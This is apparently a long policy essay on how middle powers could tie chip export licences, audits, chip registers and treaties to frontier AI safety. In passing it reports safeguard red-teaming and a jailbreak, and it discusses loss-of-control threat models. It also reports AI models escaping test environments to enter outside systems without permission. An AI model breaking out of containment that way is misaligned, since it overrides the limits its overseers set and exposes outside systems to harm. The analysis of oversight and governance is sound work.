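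This money can pay for work like that of the British institute. In the weeks before Fable 5's launch, the institute worked with the American government and private testers, who together spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. According to Anthropic, nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that removes the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. The institute's July disclosure about AI agents also gave other governments information they could not have got from a company's marketing.

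Britain has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and nothing suggests it got them by threatening to withhold supplies. Its expertise probably helped more, since skilled testers do work that is useful to the labs. Australia's agreement with Anthropic also covers safety collaboration, but an institute with A$7.5 million would struggle to do work comparable to Britain's on several models a year.

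The Fable case also shows a limit of testing by invitation. The British testers could report what they found, but Anthropic decided when to release the model and the American government decided when to withdraw it. The tests did not settle the matter either, since the American government acted in response to a narrow jailbreak within days of the launch. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Wedding Photo in Beijing* argues that safety protocols have little influence where export licences and access to compute determine the rules. A supplier that wanted to do more than advise would have to make its supply of something a lab needed depend on the test results.

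Merchant proposes narrowing the Australian institute's work to national security, including joint tests of adversaries' models with the rest of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States). This narrower focus would suit a small budget, and institutes can download and test open models without anyone's permission. But it would reveal much less about the unreleased American models that may pose the greatest risks.

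A foreign institute needs the lab's cooperation to test those and, since June, the American government's. The order applied to every foreign national and, according to Anthropic, had no exception for safety testers. A middle power negotiating for access should therefore ask for a written exemption for its institute, so that testing could continue while a model was off limits to everyone else. The American government would give up very little by agreeing, and the exemption would be most useful when a government had just decided that a model was dangerous.

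## What an export licence with a safety condition would look like

A supplier that wants a lab to do more than invite testers needs a legal way to make its supplies depend on the lab's conduct. The most obvious one is the export licence, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea already license some of the goods that AI depends on. None of them appears to have used a licence for AI safety, so the following example is hypothetical. Suppose that in 2027 the three governments adopt the same terms for exports of lithography machines and parts, EUV photoresist and high-bandwidth memory (HBM):

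- The buyer may use the goods to make AI processors only for customers that accept these terms.
- Anyone who later sells or rents out the processors must pass the terms on.
- A developer that trains models with more than 10²⁶ operations may use the processors only if an independent auditor has confirmed within the past year that it meets a stated safety standard.
- Each company must report any breach it learns of, and the exporting government may then refuse the next licence.

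### Legal grounds for a condition

The Netherlands has wide powers over exports of some chipmaking equipment. *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), a rule published in the Dutch government gazette, Staatscourant, requires a licence to export listed equipment to any country outside the EU. The applicant must name the end user, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of end use. The minister can attach conditions to a licence, and can revoke it if the exporter breaches them or for reasons of foreign or security policy. Computable, a Dutch IT publication, reported that the rule was aimed mainly at China in practice, but the rule names no country, so it could also cover exports to an ally.

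The rule depends on the EU's dual-use regulation, which governs exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Under the text in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2016)616*, a member state may control goods outside the EU's common list only for reasons of public security or human rights. According to SIPRI (2021), a 2021 revision expanded the mechanism for controlling such goods, including emerging technologies.

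The Dutch justified their rule mainly by the use of advanced chips in weapons. A condition meant to stop AI models from helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons would fit the public-security ground fairly well. A condition aimed at loss of control over AI would be more novel. ASML could argue in court that such a condition went beyond the rule's purpose, since the explanatory note says conditions are expected mostly to ensure that goods go to the stated user for the stated use.

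Governments have more freedom in defining what they control. The international list sets k in the resolution formula at 0.35, which left out DUV immersion machines. The Dutch set it at 0.25 instead:

0.25 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 36 nanometres

This put the machines below the rule's limit of 45 nanometres.

EUV machines are on the EU's common list of dual-use goods. When a member state decides whether to license listed goods, it may consider anything relevant, including its foreign policy and the intended end use. However, the EU's general authorisations let exporters send many listed goods to friendly countries without applying for a licence each time. EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls* names Australia, Canada and Japan among the destinations. The United States is also included, but Taiwan and South Korea are not.

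The Netherlands could therefore put a condition on EUV machines for TSMC in Taiwan, but probably not on those for Intel in Oregon unless the European Commission first took the United States off the list. Machines for Intel's factory in Ireland would need no export licence, because they would stay inside the EU. American labs could then turn to Intel for at least some processors made on machines without the condition.

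The same problem now probably affects the more precise DUV machines. According to Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025), the EU added them to its common list in November 2025 and the Netherlands removed them from its own list. The Dutch rule still covers the less precise machines.

Refusing parts and servicing would slow chipmakers sooner than refusing new machines, but servicing is harder to control by law. The EU regulation requires a licence for technical assistance only when the work may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. It also exempts work in the friendly countries and the minimum maintenance that a lawfully exported machine needs. Specially designed parts need an export licence, as the machines do, so the Dutch could attach their condition to the licences for those parts.

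Japan and South Korea have similar powers and gaps. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* found that American allies can generally add chips and equipment to their national control lists. Japan did this for 23 types of chipmaking equipment in 2023 under a 1949 trade law. South Korea might first have to add HBM to its list. Allies' end-use controls cover only weapons of mass destruction and military applications, though the EU's position is less clear. No ally has a real equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule. Training a commercial AI model is a civilian use, so all three governments would do better to attach a condition to export licences for listed goods than to try to control the use of AI directly.

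World trade law is a smaller obstacle. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade prohibits most export restrictions other than taxes, including restrictive licences. It makes exceptions for measures needed to protect human life and for essential security interests during an international emergency. In 2022 World Trade Organization panels rejected the American claim that such an emergency justified its steel tariffs, so a peacetime dispute over AI audits would probably not qualify either. The exception for human life looks more promising, provided the licence condition treats all countries alike. A case would take years, and the organisation's appeal body has not functioned since 2019.

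### From the machine to the lab

A Dutch licence binds ASML. The end user it names is the chipmaker, and the chips that come out of the factory are not Dutch goods. Private contracts would have to carry the condition the rest of the way:

| Sale | Document that would carry the condition | How the condition could be lost |
|---|---|---|
| ASML to TSMC | Dutch licence and TSMC's end-use statement | TSMC uses older machines, bought without the condition |
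| Japanese photoresist maker to TSMC | Japanese licence for each contract | The supplier ships from a factory outside Japan |
| SK Hynix or Samsung to Nvidia | Korean licence and Nvidia's end-use statement | Nvidia buys from Micron |
| TSMC to Nvidia | Manufacturing contract | TSMC cannot tell which chips the condition covers |
| Nvidia to a server maker, then a cloud company | Sales contracts and an entry in a chip register | A buyer resells or smuggles the processors |
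| Cloud company to the lab | Rental agreement | The lab rents through another company |

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Because so few companies are involved, contracts early in the AI supply chain are fairly easy to supervise. Later contracts are harder to supervise, because Nvidia has many customers and a cloud company can rent the same processor to a different user every hour.

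TSMC could avoid a safety condition attached only to new lithography machines, because old and new machines make indistinguishable chips. A year's deliveries add only about a fifth to the EUV machines already in use, so TSMC could use all the new ones for phone chips and make AI processors on the old ones. Governments could borrow the proportional accounting used for uranium and apply the condition to the new machines' share of all processors, but that would still leave most processors outside it. Attaching the condition to parts would work better, because every machine eventually needs new ones. TSMC could accept the terms for everything made on any machine that received a new part.

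A safety condition suits memory exports better than lithography exports. An HBM stack stays inside one processor, so a Korean licence could cover every processor containing at least one Korean stack. The condition would also pass through fewer companies on its way to the lab, because it would not have to go through the chipmaker. Japan could recheck the buyer's conduct with each new photoresist contract.

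Some labs would need fewer contracts because one company covers most of the chain. Google, for example, designs its own AI processors, runs a cloud business and develops frontier models. The condition would have to be in the chipmaker's or memory supplier's contract with Google or its design partners, and nobody outside Google would see what happened to the processors afterwards.

Enforcement is the weakest part of the scheme. The Dutch government could not fine a lab that broke the terms. It could refuse ASML's next licence, but that would punish ASML and TSMC for the conduct of a company that may deal with neither. A fairer rule would make each company responsible only for its direct customers. The company would have to get their written agreement to the terms, check that they passed the terms on to their own customers, and stop deliveries when an auditor reported a breach. Even then, TSMC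 would cut off a customer as large as Nvidia only if losing ASML's parts looked worse.

### The White House accord as a safety standard

Developers would resist a demanding new standard, but many of them have already accepted a modest one. On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

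1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. They should also stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the response.

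In December the companies agreed to deadlines. Each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord is still voluntary and sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

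The accord would appeal to a supplier mainly because American labs have signed it and could hardly call it impossible to meet. Nvidia has signed it too, so a clause about the accord in its sales contracts would not introduce an idea new to the company. But Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which own much of the world's AI computing power, have not signed, and neither has any Chinese developer.

Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not specify who may conduct an audit, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm that helped to design a lab's controls could later give them a favourable report. It could also agree to examine only a few risks, and customers might mistake its findings for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but such rules are standard in financial auditing.

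A new standard could require much more. Belfield proposes that developers notify the government before a frontier training run and eventually submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. They would also protect model weights, accept audits of data centres and let outsiders test models before release. Only developers that complied would get access to large numbers of advanced chips. But his plan relies mainly on the governments that regulate the labs, with an international agency to check the national rules, and the three suppliers would have to act without those governments or such an agency.

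A standard can also be too strict to use. Belfield cites a RAND scale with five levels of security against theft, and in 2024 he wrote that no AI company had reached the third. A licence that required the fourth level at that time would have amounted to a ban on supplying frontier labs, because none could have qualified.

The most workable choice is probably the accord with a few additions. The licence could bar auditors from assessing controls they helped design, set a yearly deadline for their reports, and require the lab to send the findings to a government safety institute. This would change the companies' behaviour only a little as long as they kept their promises. It would matter more if a later administration abandoned the accord or a lab decided its audits were too expensive, because a lab that broke its promises would then risk losing chips.

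### What inspectors could check

An audit can show whether a lab has the controls it describes, and whether they worked when the auditor tried them. It might also reveal weaknesses before they cause an accident. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and entered outside systems without permission. An auditor who examined those environments might have found that the models could reach the internet. But auditors depend heavily on records that the lab provides, and they cannot easily prove that the lab hasn't trained another model somewhere they were never shown.

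A chip register would give each processor an identity number and record every change of owner. Inspectors could then pick numbers at random and ask to see the processors. If a share f of the processors has gone missing and the inspectors check n of them, the chance of noticing is about:

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of the registered processors are missing, checking 300 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing, even at a site with 100,000. These checks would cost little and help against smuggling, but a register would not show what the processors had been used for.

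Location verification can make some visits unnecessary. A trusted server sends the processor a message, and the processor signs a reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that takes 5 milliseconds proves that the processor is within 500 kilometres of the server:

200 × 5 ÷ 2 = 500 kilometres

An owner can make the processor seem further away by delaying a reply, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing the key. The method shows where a processor is, but not who is renting it.

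Auditors can learn more about training from data-centre records. Belfield describes regular, anonymised usage reports, and a proposal to send cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing, which protects the lab's secrets.

Such records can put an upper bound on how much training a lab could have done. A processor like Nvidia's H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. A site with 100,000 of them would take 29 days to reach 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the hypothetical licence. If the records left 8% of the site's work over a year unaccounted for, that gap would be just large enough to hide a run of that size.

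The problem is worse for larger labs. With a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, a gap of only half a percent would have been enough. Inspectors could raise the threshold as labs grow, but a higher threshold might miss dangerous models trained by more efficient methods.

None of these methods shows whether a lab trained its model carefully. To judge that, an inspector would need to see the training data, the test results and what the lab decided when a test went badly. This requires access to staff and internal documents, which only an audit or a legal order can provide. Registers and location checks are useful mainly because they make it harder for the lab to hide a second training programme from the auditor.

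### Likely responses

The American government would probably object more to the principle of such a licence than to its standard. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the accord's terms as an instruction to the companies to press ahead and police themselves. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A licence that used the accord would turn a voluntary American promise into a foreign regulation, and officials in The Hague, Tokyo and Seoul would decide whether American labs had kept it.

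Washington could respond by restricting American parts for ASML or by threatening tariffs on Korean memory. Copying the accord would make such retaliation harder to justify in public but no less harmful. The suppliers would have a better chance if Congress turned the audits into law, because the condition would then help to enforce an American rule. The accord acknowledges that its measures might one day become law.

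China would have the opposite complaint. It would be unlikely to accept a standard written in the White House, and could reasonably ask why its developers should keep a promise they never made. A neutral text, perhaps from an international standards body, would be easier to justify in Beijing but would lose much of its appeal to American labs.

China also has more ways to retaliate than it used to. CSIS counts at least five laws since 2020 that add to China's economic weapons, and rules from October 2024 created a blacklist similar to the American one. In 2022 the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China "won't just swallow" Dutch cooperation with American controls. A condition that also applied to American labs would at least be harder to portray as part of those controls.

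Frontier labs might not strongly oppose a modest condition. An audit costs little compared with what they spend on processors, and if every lab had to have one, competitors couldn't save money by skipping it. Cloud companies would have more to lose, because they would have to reveal information about their customers. Chipmakers would worry most about delays, since an idle factory is extremely expensive.

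Companies would also buy early. Japan and the Netherlands announced their equipment controls in March 2023 but didn't begin enforcing them until July and September respectively. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by CSIS, Chinese imports of chipmaking equipment reached $5 billion in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A safety condition announced six months ahead would also give labs and chipmakers time to stockpile, although the memory shortage would make that hard for HBM.

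### Reporting duties and faster licences

A government could begin by requiring exporters to report which chip designers and developers their customers supply, and whether those developers have had an outside audit. No exporter would lose a licence over its answers. Dutch customs can already request a sales contract and an end-use statement, so the Netherlands might be able to start without a new law. The answers would show whether exporters can get this information through the supply chain at all, which the government would need to know before it attached a binding condition.

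The burden on exporters would be small. When the Netherlands introduced its rule in 2023, it expected 24 licence applications at first and about 20 a year afterwards, costing companies no more than €54,000 a year in total. Tracing TSMC's customers would cost more, and TSMC and Nvidia would do most of the work. They might refuse to name their customers to protect commercial secrets. Having them report confidentially to the government, with only totals made public, would partly address that concern.

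Exporters could also test a condition before it became policy. They can submit a trial application for chipmaking equipment using the form from Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax authority. ASML and the government could use one to find out privately whether a chipmaker would sign the proposed statement.

Governments could also reward audited supply chains with faster licences. EU law already distinguishes between an individual licence, which covers one end user, and a global licence, which can cover several users and countries. Exporters with a global licence normally need an internal compliance programme. The Dutch could offer global licences for machines and parts if the chipmaker agreed to track its AI processors, and review all other shipments individually. Japan did something similar in 2019 when it withdrew bulk licences for exports to South Korea, although its aim was to apply pressure.

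A chipmaker that declined to ask its customers for an audit certificate would still get its machines, but later, so the American government would have less reason to retaliate. The delay would have to be long enough to persuade chipmakers to ask for the certificate, but too short for anyone to call it an embargo. During a shortage, a few weeks might be enough.

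## A proposed treaty of middle powers against superintelligence

An export licence with an audit clause would still let labs train ever more capable models. Researchers at the London AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI have proposed a much stricter measure, a treaty among middle powers. Its members would restrict trade in AI with non-members and punish any state that came close to building superintelligence. Most plans for halting AI begin with an agreement between the United States and China, but under this one middle powers would start without them and try to pressure them into joining.

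### Why middle powers might lose any race

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same researchers, makes the case for such a treaty. The researchers expect AI to take over most of the work of improving AI. Whoever had the best AI would then improve it fastest, so their lead would grow until they could overpower every other state. The researchers think such a race could end in three ways: one superpower wins, humanity loses control of the technology and perhaps dies out, or the superpower that is behind attacks while it still can and starts a major war.

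A middle power that cannot compete might ally itself with one superpower, a strategy the researchers call the "Vassal's Wager". It works only if the ally wins, keeps control of its AI and avoids a war. If these outcomes were independent and each had an even chance, the wager would succeed one time in eight. Even if it succeeded, the middle power would have no protection against its ally.

The argument depends mostly on a forecast that a lead in AI will grow by itself. Labs already use AI heavily in their own research, but the best open Chinese models are still close behind the American ones. The proposal also covers a future in which progress stalls before AI can automate its own development. In that case, middle powers could still lose diplomatic influence if foreign AI companies took over much of their economies. That risk is more plausible, but it is more a reason to bargain over AI than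 to ban superintelligence.

### How the treaty would work

The treaty would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, governments could sign without having to pay much or provoke a superpower. Afterwards, members would have three kinds of obligations and powers:

- Trade limits. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them.
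- Penalties. The treaty would define red lines for dangerous research and fix the response to each breach in advance. Responses would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, a broad embargo and finally complete economic isolation.
- Self-defence. Members would treat the most dangerous research as equivalent to an armed attack, which would give them a claimed right to use force.

A country could avoid all this by joining and letting inspectors verify that it was not developing superintelligence.

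The proposal cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. The convention forbids members to trade certain chemicals with non-members, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification in 1997 partly because they feared losing foreign customers. But the United States had helped write the convention and had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons.

The import limits might hurt AI companies sooner than the export controls. The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada and India produce about a third of world GDP. If they all joined, and AI spending were proportional to GDP, members would make up about 40% of the market outside China, where the leading American labs do not sell. The limits would also hurt members immediately, because their own companies and hospitals would lose the best models. Anton Leicht writes in *The Awareness Gap* that the superpowers' home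 markets might sustain progress even if much of the world restricted AI, but that investment would be less ambitious.

The researchers hope that the coalition will grow until one superpower can badly damage the other by joining. The plan cleverly uses the rivalry between the United States and China, but it works only if one of them would rather stop the race than win it.

The claim of self-defence is much harder to justify. The United Nations Charter allows force in response to an armed attack, and some governments argue that they may also act against an imminent one. Few would accept that training a model qualifies as either. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but the researchers doubt that a nuclear threat would deter a superpower, because the red line would be vague and the response all or nothing. A conventional strike on a data centre in Texas could start a war with the United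 States, which protects many of the treaty's likely members.

### Which countries could reach 20%

The shares below are rounded and use International Monetary Fund estimates of GDP at market exchange rates and United Nations estimates of population, both for 2025.

| Coalition | World GDP | World population | Reaches the trigger? | Chip chokepoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, South Korea, Japan, Australia, Canada | 10% | 3% | No | EUV machines, HBM, EUV photoresist |
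| The same five and India | 13% | 21% | No | The same three |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada | 30% | 9% | No | The same three |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, India | 34% | 27% | Yes | The same three |
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes | The same three |
| EU and India | 22% | 23% | Yes | EUV machines |
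| India, Britain, France, Italy, Spain, Brazil, Canada, Mexico, Australia | 21% | 26% | Yes | None |

Rich countries can easily reach the GDP threshold but fall far short on population. India has about 18% of the world's people, so the quickest way to reach the trigger includes it. Without India, the rich countries in the table would need all four of the large developing countries in the fifth row. India could therefore ask for a lot in return for joining. Russia had a similar advantage with the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, which could not reach its emissions threshold without Russia after the United States pulled out. Russia ratified it in 2004, a few months after the EU agreed to support its entry to the World Trade Organization.

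The trigger also doesn't measure whether members could impose an effective chip embargo. The nine countries in the last row could bring the treaty into force without controlling any of the three chokepoints. The EU and India would control ASML's machines but not South Korea's memory, and an embargo on memory would take effect much faster.

The treaty could instead name South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan as essential members, but any one of them could then block it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until all 44 states it names have ratified it, and it is still not in force thirty years after it opened for signature.

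Taiwan would seriously complicate the treaty. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, so it could not easily sign, and it would be reluctant to defy Washington. If Taiwan stayed outside, members would have to cut off TSMC.

Opinions differ on whether middle powers could form such a bloc. Asialink's *The promise of a middle-power alliance* argues that a united group could rival the influence of the United States and China, since its members are strong in different areas, such as energy, finance and natural resources. The German Marshall Fund's *An Emerging Middle Powers Alignment?* says that middle powers have no common ideology and that their interests often conflict, though it expects small groups to cooperate on specific goals. An arrangement among the main chip suppliers would fit that pattern better than a treaty covering a fifth of humanity.

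### Shared retaliation and the reward for defecting

Members would act together so that no single government had to go first. The Netherlands has mostly faced Washington alone in its disputes over ASML. Under the treaty, a breach would automatically trigger penalties, and a superpower that wanted to retaliate would have to do so against every member at once, which would spread the damage among them.

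The superpower could instead punish one member severely and offer another a favourable deal. The SAIS Observer's *From CoCom to Collapse* (2026) says China's practice of pressing and rewarding countries one by one keeps them from seeing it as a common threat. The United States has also negotiated tariffs separately with many of its allies.

The cost of withholding supplies would fall on just a few members. At the rate of the third quarter of 2026, Samsung and SK Hynix earn about $65 billion a year from HBM, and ASML's sales are about $54 billion a year. Brazil and India would lose almost no such revenue. A compensation fund could solve this problem. Replacing all of the three companies' lost revenue would cost about 0.3% of the GDP of the coalition that includes India. It would be much harder to compensate South Korea for losing American military protection.

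How much a member could gain by defecting depends on what it supplies. If Brazil quietly let its companies keep using American models, the treaty would probably survive. If South Korea resumed memory exports, that alone would end the most effective part of the embargo. The United States would therefore have a strong reason to offer South Korea a generous deal, such as an exemption from chip tariffs and a stronger defence commitment. Other members could threaten to punish South Korea for leaving, but they also need its chips.

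CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, is a discouraging precedent. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) found that its list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to defect. The Soviet Union still obtained important technologies. CoCom had these problems even with a superpower to lead it and a common enemy. A coalition of middle powers would have no superpower, and it would have a common enemy only if its members came to see superintelligence as one.

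The coalition might not have to last forever. Its designers expect superpowers to build their own chip supply chains within a few years, so an embargo could only delay them. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) is more doubtful that superpowers could replace the suppliers, whose expertise took decades to accumulate and whose products developed alongside one another. ASML's history supports that view for lithography. But a long monopoly would not help much if the coalition soon broke up.

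### Agreements that start with the great powers

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without making others follow, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years.

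Their agreement limits training by the number of operations:

- Below 10²² operations, developers need no approval.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴, they need approval and monitoring.
- Above 10²⁴, training is forbidden.

The upper limit of 10²⁴ operations is a hundredth of the threshold in Californian law. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take about five years to reach that limit. The agreement would also ban research that makes AI more capable or the rules easier to evade. If methods kept improving threefold a year, developers could get the results of a 10²⁶ run from 10²⁴ operations in a little over four years.

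Middle powers would have a supporting role. The United States and China would form the first executive council, which could later admit states with particular influence over AI development. In an online post, MIRI names Taiwan and the Netherlands as key participants because of their place in the chip supply chain. Countries outside the agreement would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment, and members could ban imports of their AI services. A country that wanted to leave would have to spend twelve months helping to neutralise its large chip clusters. MIRI's *Summary* accepts, as a last resort, narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence.

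Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions later. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), an essay published in July similarly urged the United States and China to agree on a "verified slowdown" that would spread development over perhaps a decade. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) doubts that states would accept the monitoring such an agreement needs, and compares the obstacles with those that defeated early plans for international control of atomic energy.

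Belfield suggests a less drastic Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would certify that a country regulated frontier AI properly, and only certified countries could import large numbers of advanced chips. The plan would need only five participants at first: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Stockpiling need not be a problem, he argues, because chips go out of date so quickly that buyers have to keep replacing them.

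| | Middle-power treaty | MIRI agreement | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First members | States with 20% of world GDP and population | United States and China | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
| Main demand | No superintelligence | No large training runs or research towards superintelligence | Certified safeguards on frontier AI |
| What outsiders lose | AI hardware, sales of AI services and eventually most trade | Chips, chipmaking equipment and sales of AI services | Large purchases of advanced chips |

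Belfield's plan suits the chip suppliers best, because it asks them to extend controls they already apply alongside the United States. But it gives them little power over American labs, since Washington would be one of the governments enforcing it. Belfield warns that the plan could encourage smuggling and research into methods that need fewer chips. Countries such as Saudi Arabia might resent having to qualify, and China might see the agreement as another attempt to contain it, although the agreement would offer China a way to regain access to chips.

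### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Critics of all these plans often say that a state would be foolish to stop, because its rival would carry on. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tested that claim in May with a game-theoretic model. Two states each choose to race or to pause. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, which is a disaster for both. The model uses these quantities:

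- C is the cost of that disaster. A safe victory is worth 1, so C = 2 means the disaster is twice as bad as victory is good.
- W, from 0 to 1, is how much more the winner gets than the loser.
- s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85.
- σ is the uncertainty over whether the more advanced state will win.
- P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

A state does better to pause, provided its rival also pauses, when:

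C ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1, where B = (1 − s) ÷ σ

Suppose the two are equally strong, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low (P = 0.5, W = 1, σ = 0.1). B is then 1.5, and the threshold is:

1 ÷ 0.15 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1 = 1.59

Below 1.59, both states race. A second formula gives the point at which a state would pause even if its rival raced, about 8.9 in this case. Between the two values, both would be better off pausing, but each will race if it expects the other to. Verification and diplomacy matter most in this range.

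The result changes when one state is far ahead. If the leader would win 95% of the time, it has almost no reason to race, while the state behind keeps racing until C exceeds about 3.9. This complicates the middle-power treaty, which depends on one superpower eventually preferring a halt. The weaker superpower would be the last to give up its chance of winning, even though it might seem the most likely to join.

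The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers. If the risk is 5%, the first threshold rises from 1.59 to 2.9. Roussel and colleagues assume that each state acts as a single rational player, chooses only once and has two options. They expect that adding more competitors would leave less room for a moratorium. The model does not include middle powers. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), by Philip Root, also concentrates on the United States and China.

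The formula can still show what the treaty's penalties might achieve. A penalty for racing equal to 10% of the value of a safe victory would cut the first threshold by about half, from 1.59 to about 0.8. But a government that expected superintelligence to bring it world dominance might not consider any trade embargo that large a penalty.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly see loss of control as harmful. Their evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. The polls measure public opinion rather than the views of governments, and some of the policy evidence is out of date. For example, they cite President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Two of the seven researchers also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.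 The mathematics shows that a moratorium could be rational, but it doesn't show that either superpower is close to wanting one.

### Leicht's objections

Leicht rejected the whole approach in January 2026, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. The essay praises the Conjecture and ControlAI paper for being honest about what it would take to influence the superpowers from outside. But it argues that the paper's own account shows the attempt would fail, because the plan commits countries fully, gives them no easy way out and rewards any that defect.

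The broader objection is that middle powers have had little success shaping how others develop AI. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcement of its AI Act, and Leicht expects developers to turn to the American government for help whenever a rule becomes too burdensome. Calls at the United Nations for red lines on AI have barely reached the most powerful decision-makers. Leicht thinks regulation of foreign companies works best when mid-level officials can negotiate it without much public attention. AI is now too prominent for that, and even a Democratic president would be unlikely to welcome European rules for American labs.

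Leicht also thinks these campaigns do harm. In the United States, opponents can accuse safety advocates of trying to import European regulation. By openly describing foreign laws as a way to constrain American companies, advocates have made the US government more hostile to treaties in general. In middle powers, advocates are asking governments with tight budgets and urgent security problems to use their limited influence on a global cause. Leicht expects that the proposed treaty would offend people on all sides if it became well known.

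The alternative is to help middle powers cope with AI they cannot stop. Leicht would put more money and talent into defences against AI-assisted crime and terrorism, and into preparing economies for the loss of jobs and tax revenue to foreign AI companies. Middle powers may suffer from misuse first, because their people are rich targets and their governments are slow to prepare. This work would also make conflict less likely, and a stronger group of middle powers might one day regain some influence over AI development.

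Leicht concedes that countries in the chip supply chain "have real leverage" and might use it to halt AI development if they felt sufficiently threatened. Leicht calls this "economically suicidal" but thinks a government could still choose it if the next few years went badly enough. In *The Awareness Gap*, written in June 2025, Leicht had already described export controls on ASML's machines as an "appealing desperation move".

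### How advocates reply, and what supports each side

Leicht has more evidence about past failures than the advocates do. The delays to the AI Act are documented. Schwab and colleagues found binding testing duties only in the EU, and they add that almost every official body that evaluates AI lacks the power to act on its findings. But they consider Leicht's case unproven, because earlier surveys did not record what duties each law imposed. They cite one argument that developers will follow the EU's safety code everywhere because changing a model for each market is expensive. They also cite an opposing argument that developers can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork.

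None of this is direct evidence about a chip embargo, which would put much more pressure on labs than a regulation with delayed enforcement. Leicht's forecast that no American government would give way to such pressure is plausible, given how Washington has treated the Netherlands and South Korea over much smaller disagreements.

The claim that campaigns for a treaty damage safety work elsewhere is harder to assess. Leicht supports it with political observation, but not with a survey or a comparison of countries. Roussel and colleagues cite polling in which 64% of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Many Americans may therefore share the treaty's goal, but they might not tolerate a foreign embargo to achieve it.

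Scher and colleagues dispute that better defences would be enough. Some technologies, perhaps including biological weapons, may be much cheaper to use than to defend against, and attackers could gain a new ability before defenders had time to prepare. Leicht's approach would also do little if humanity lost control of a superintelligence. Both sides are making predictions, but defences against cyberattacks are useful whether or not superintelligence arrives, so a government can justify paying for them now.

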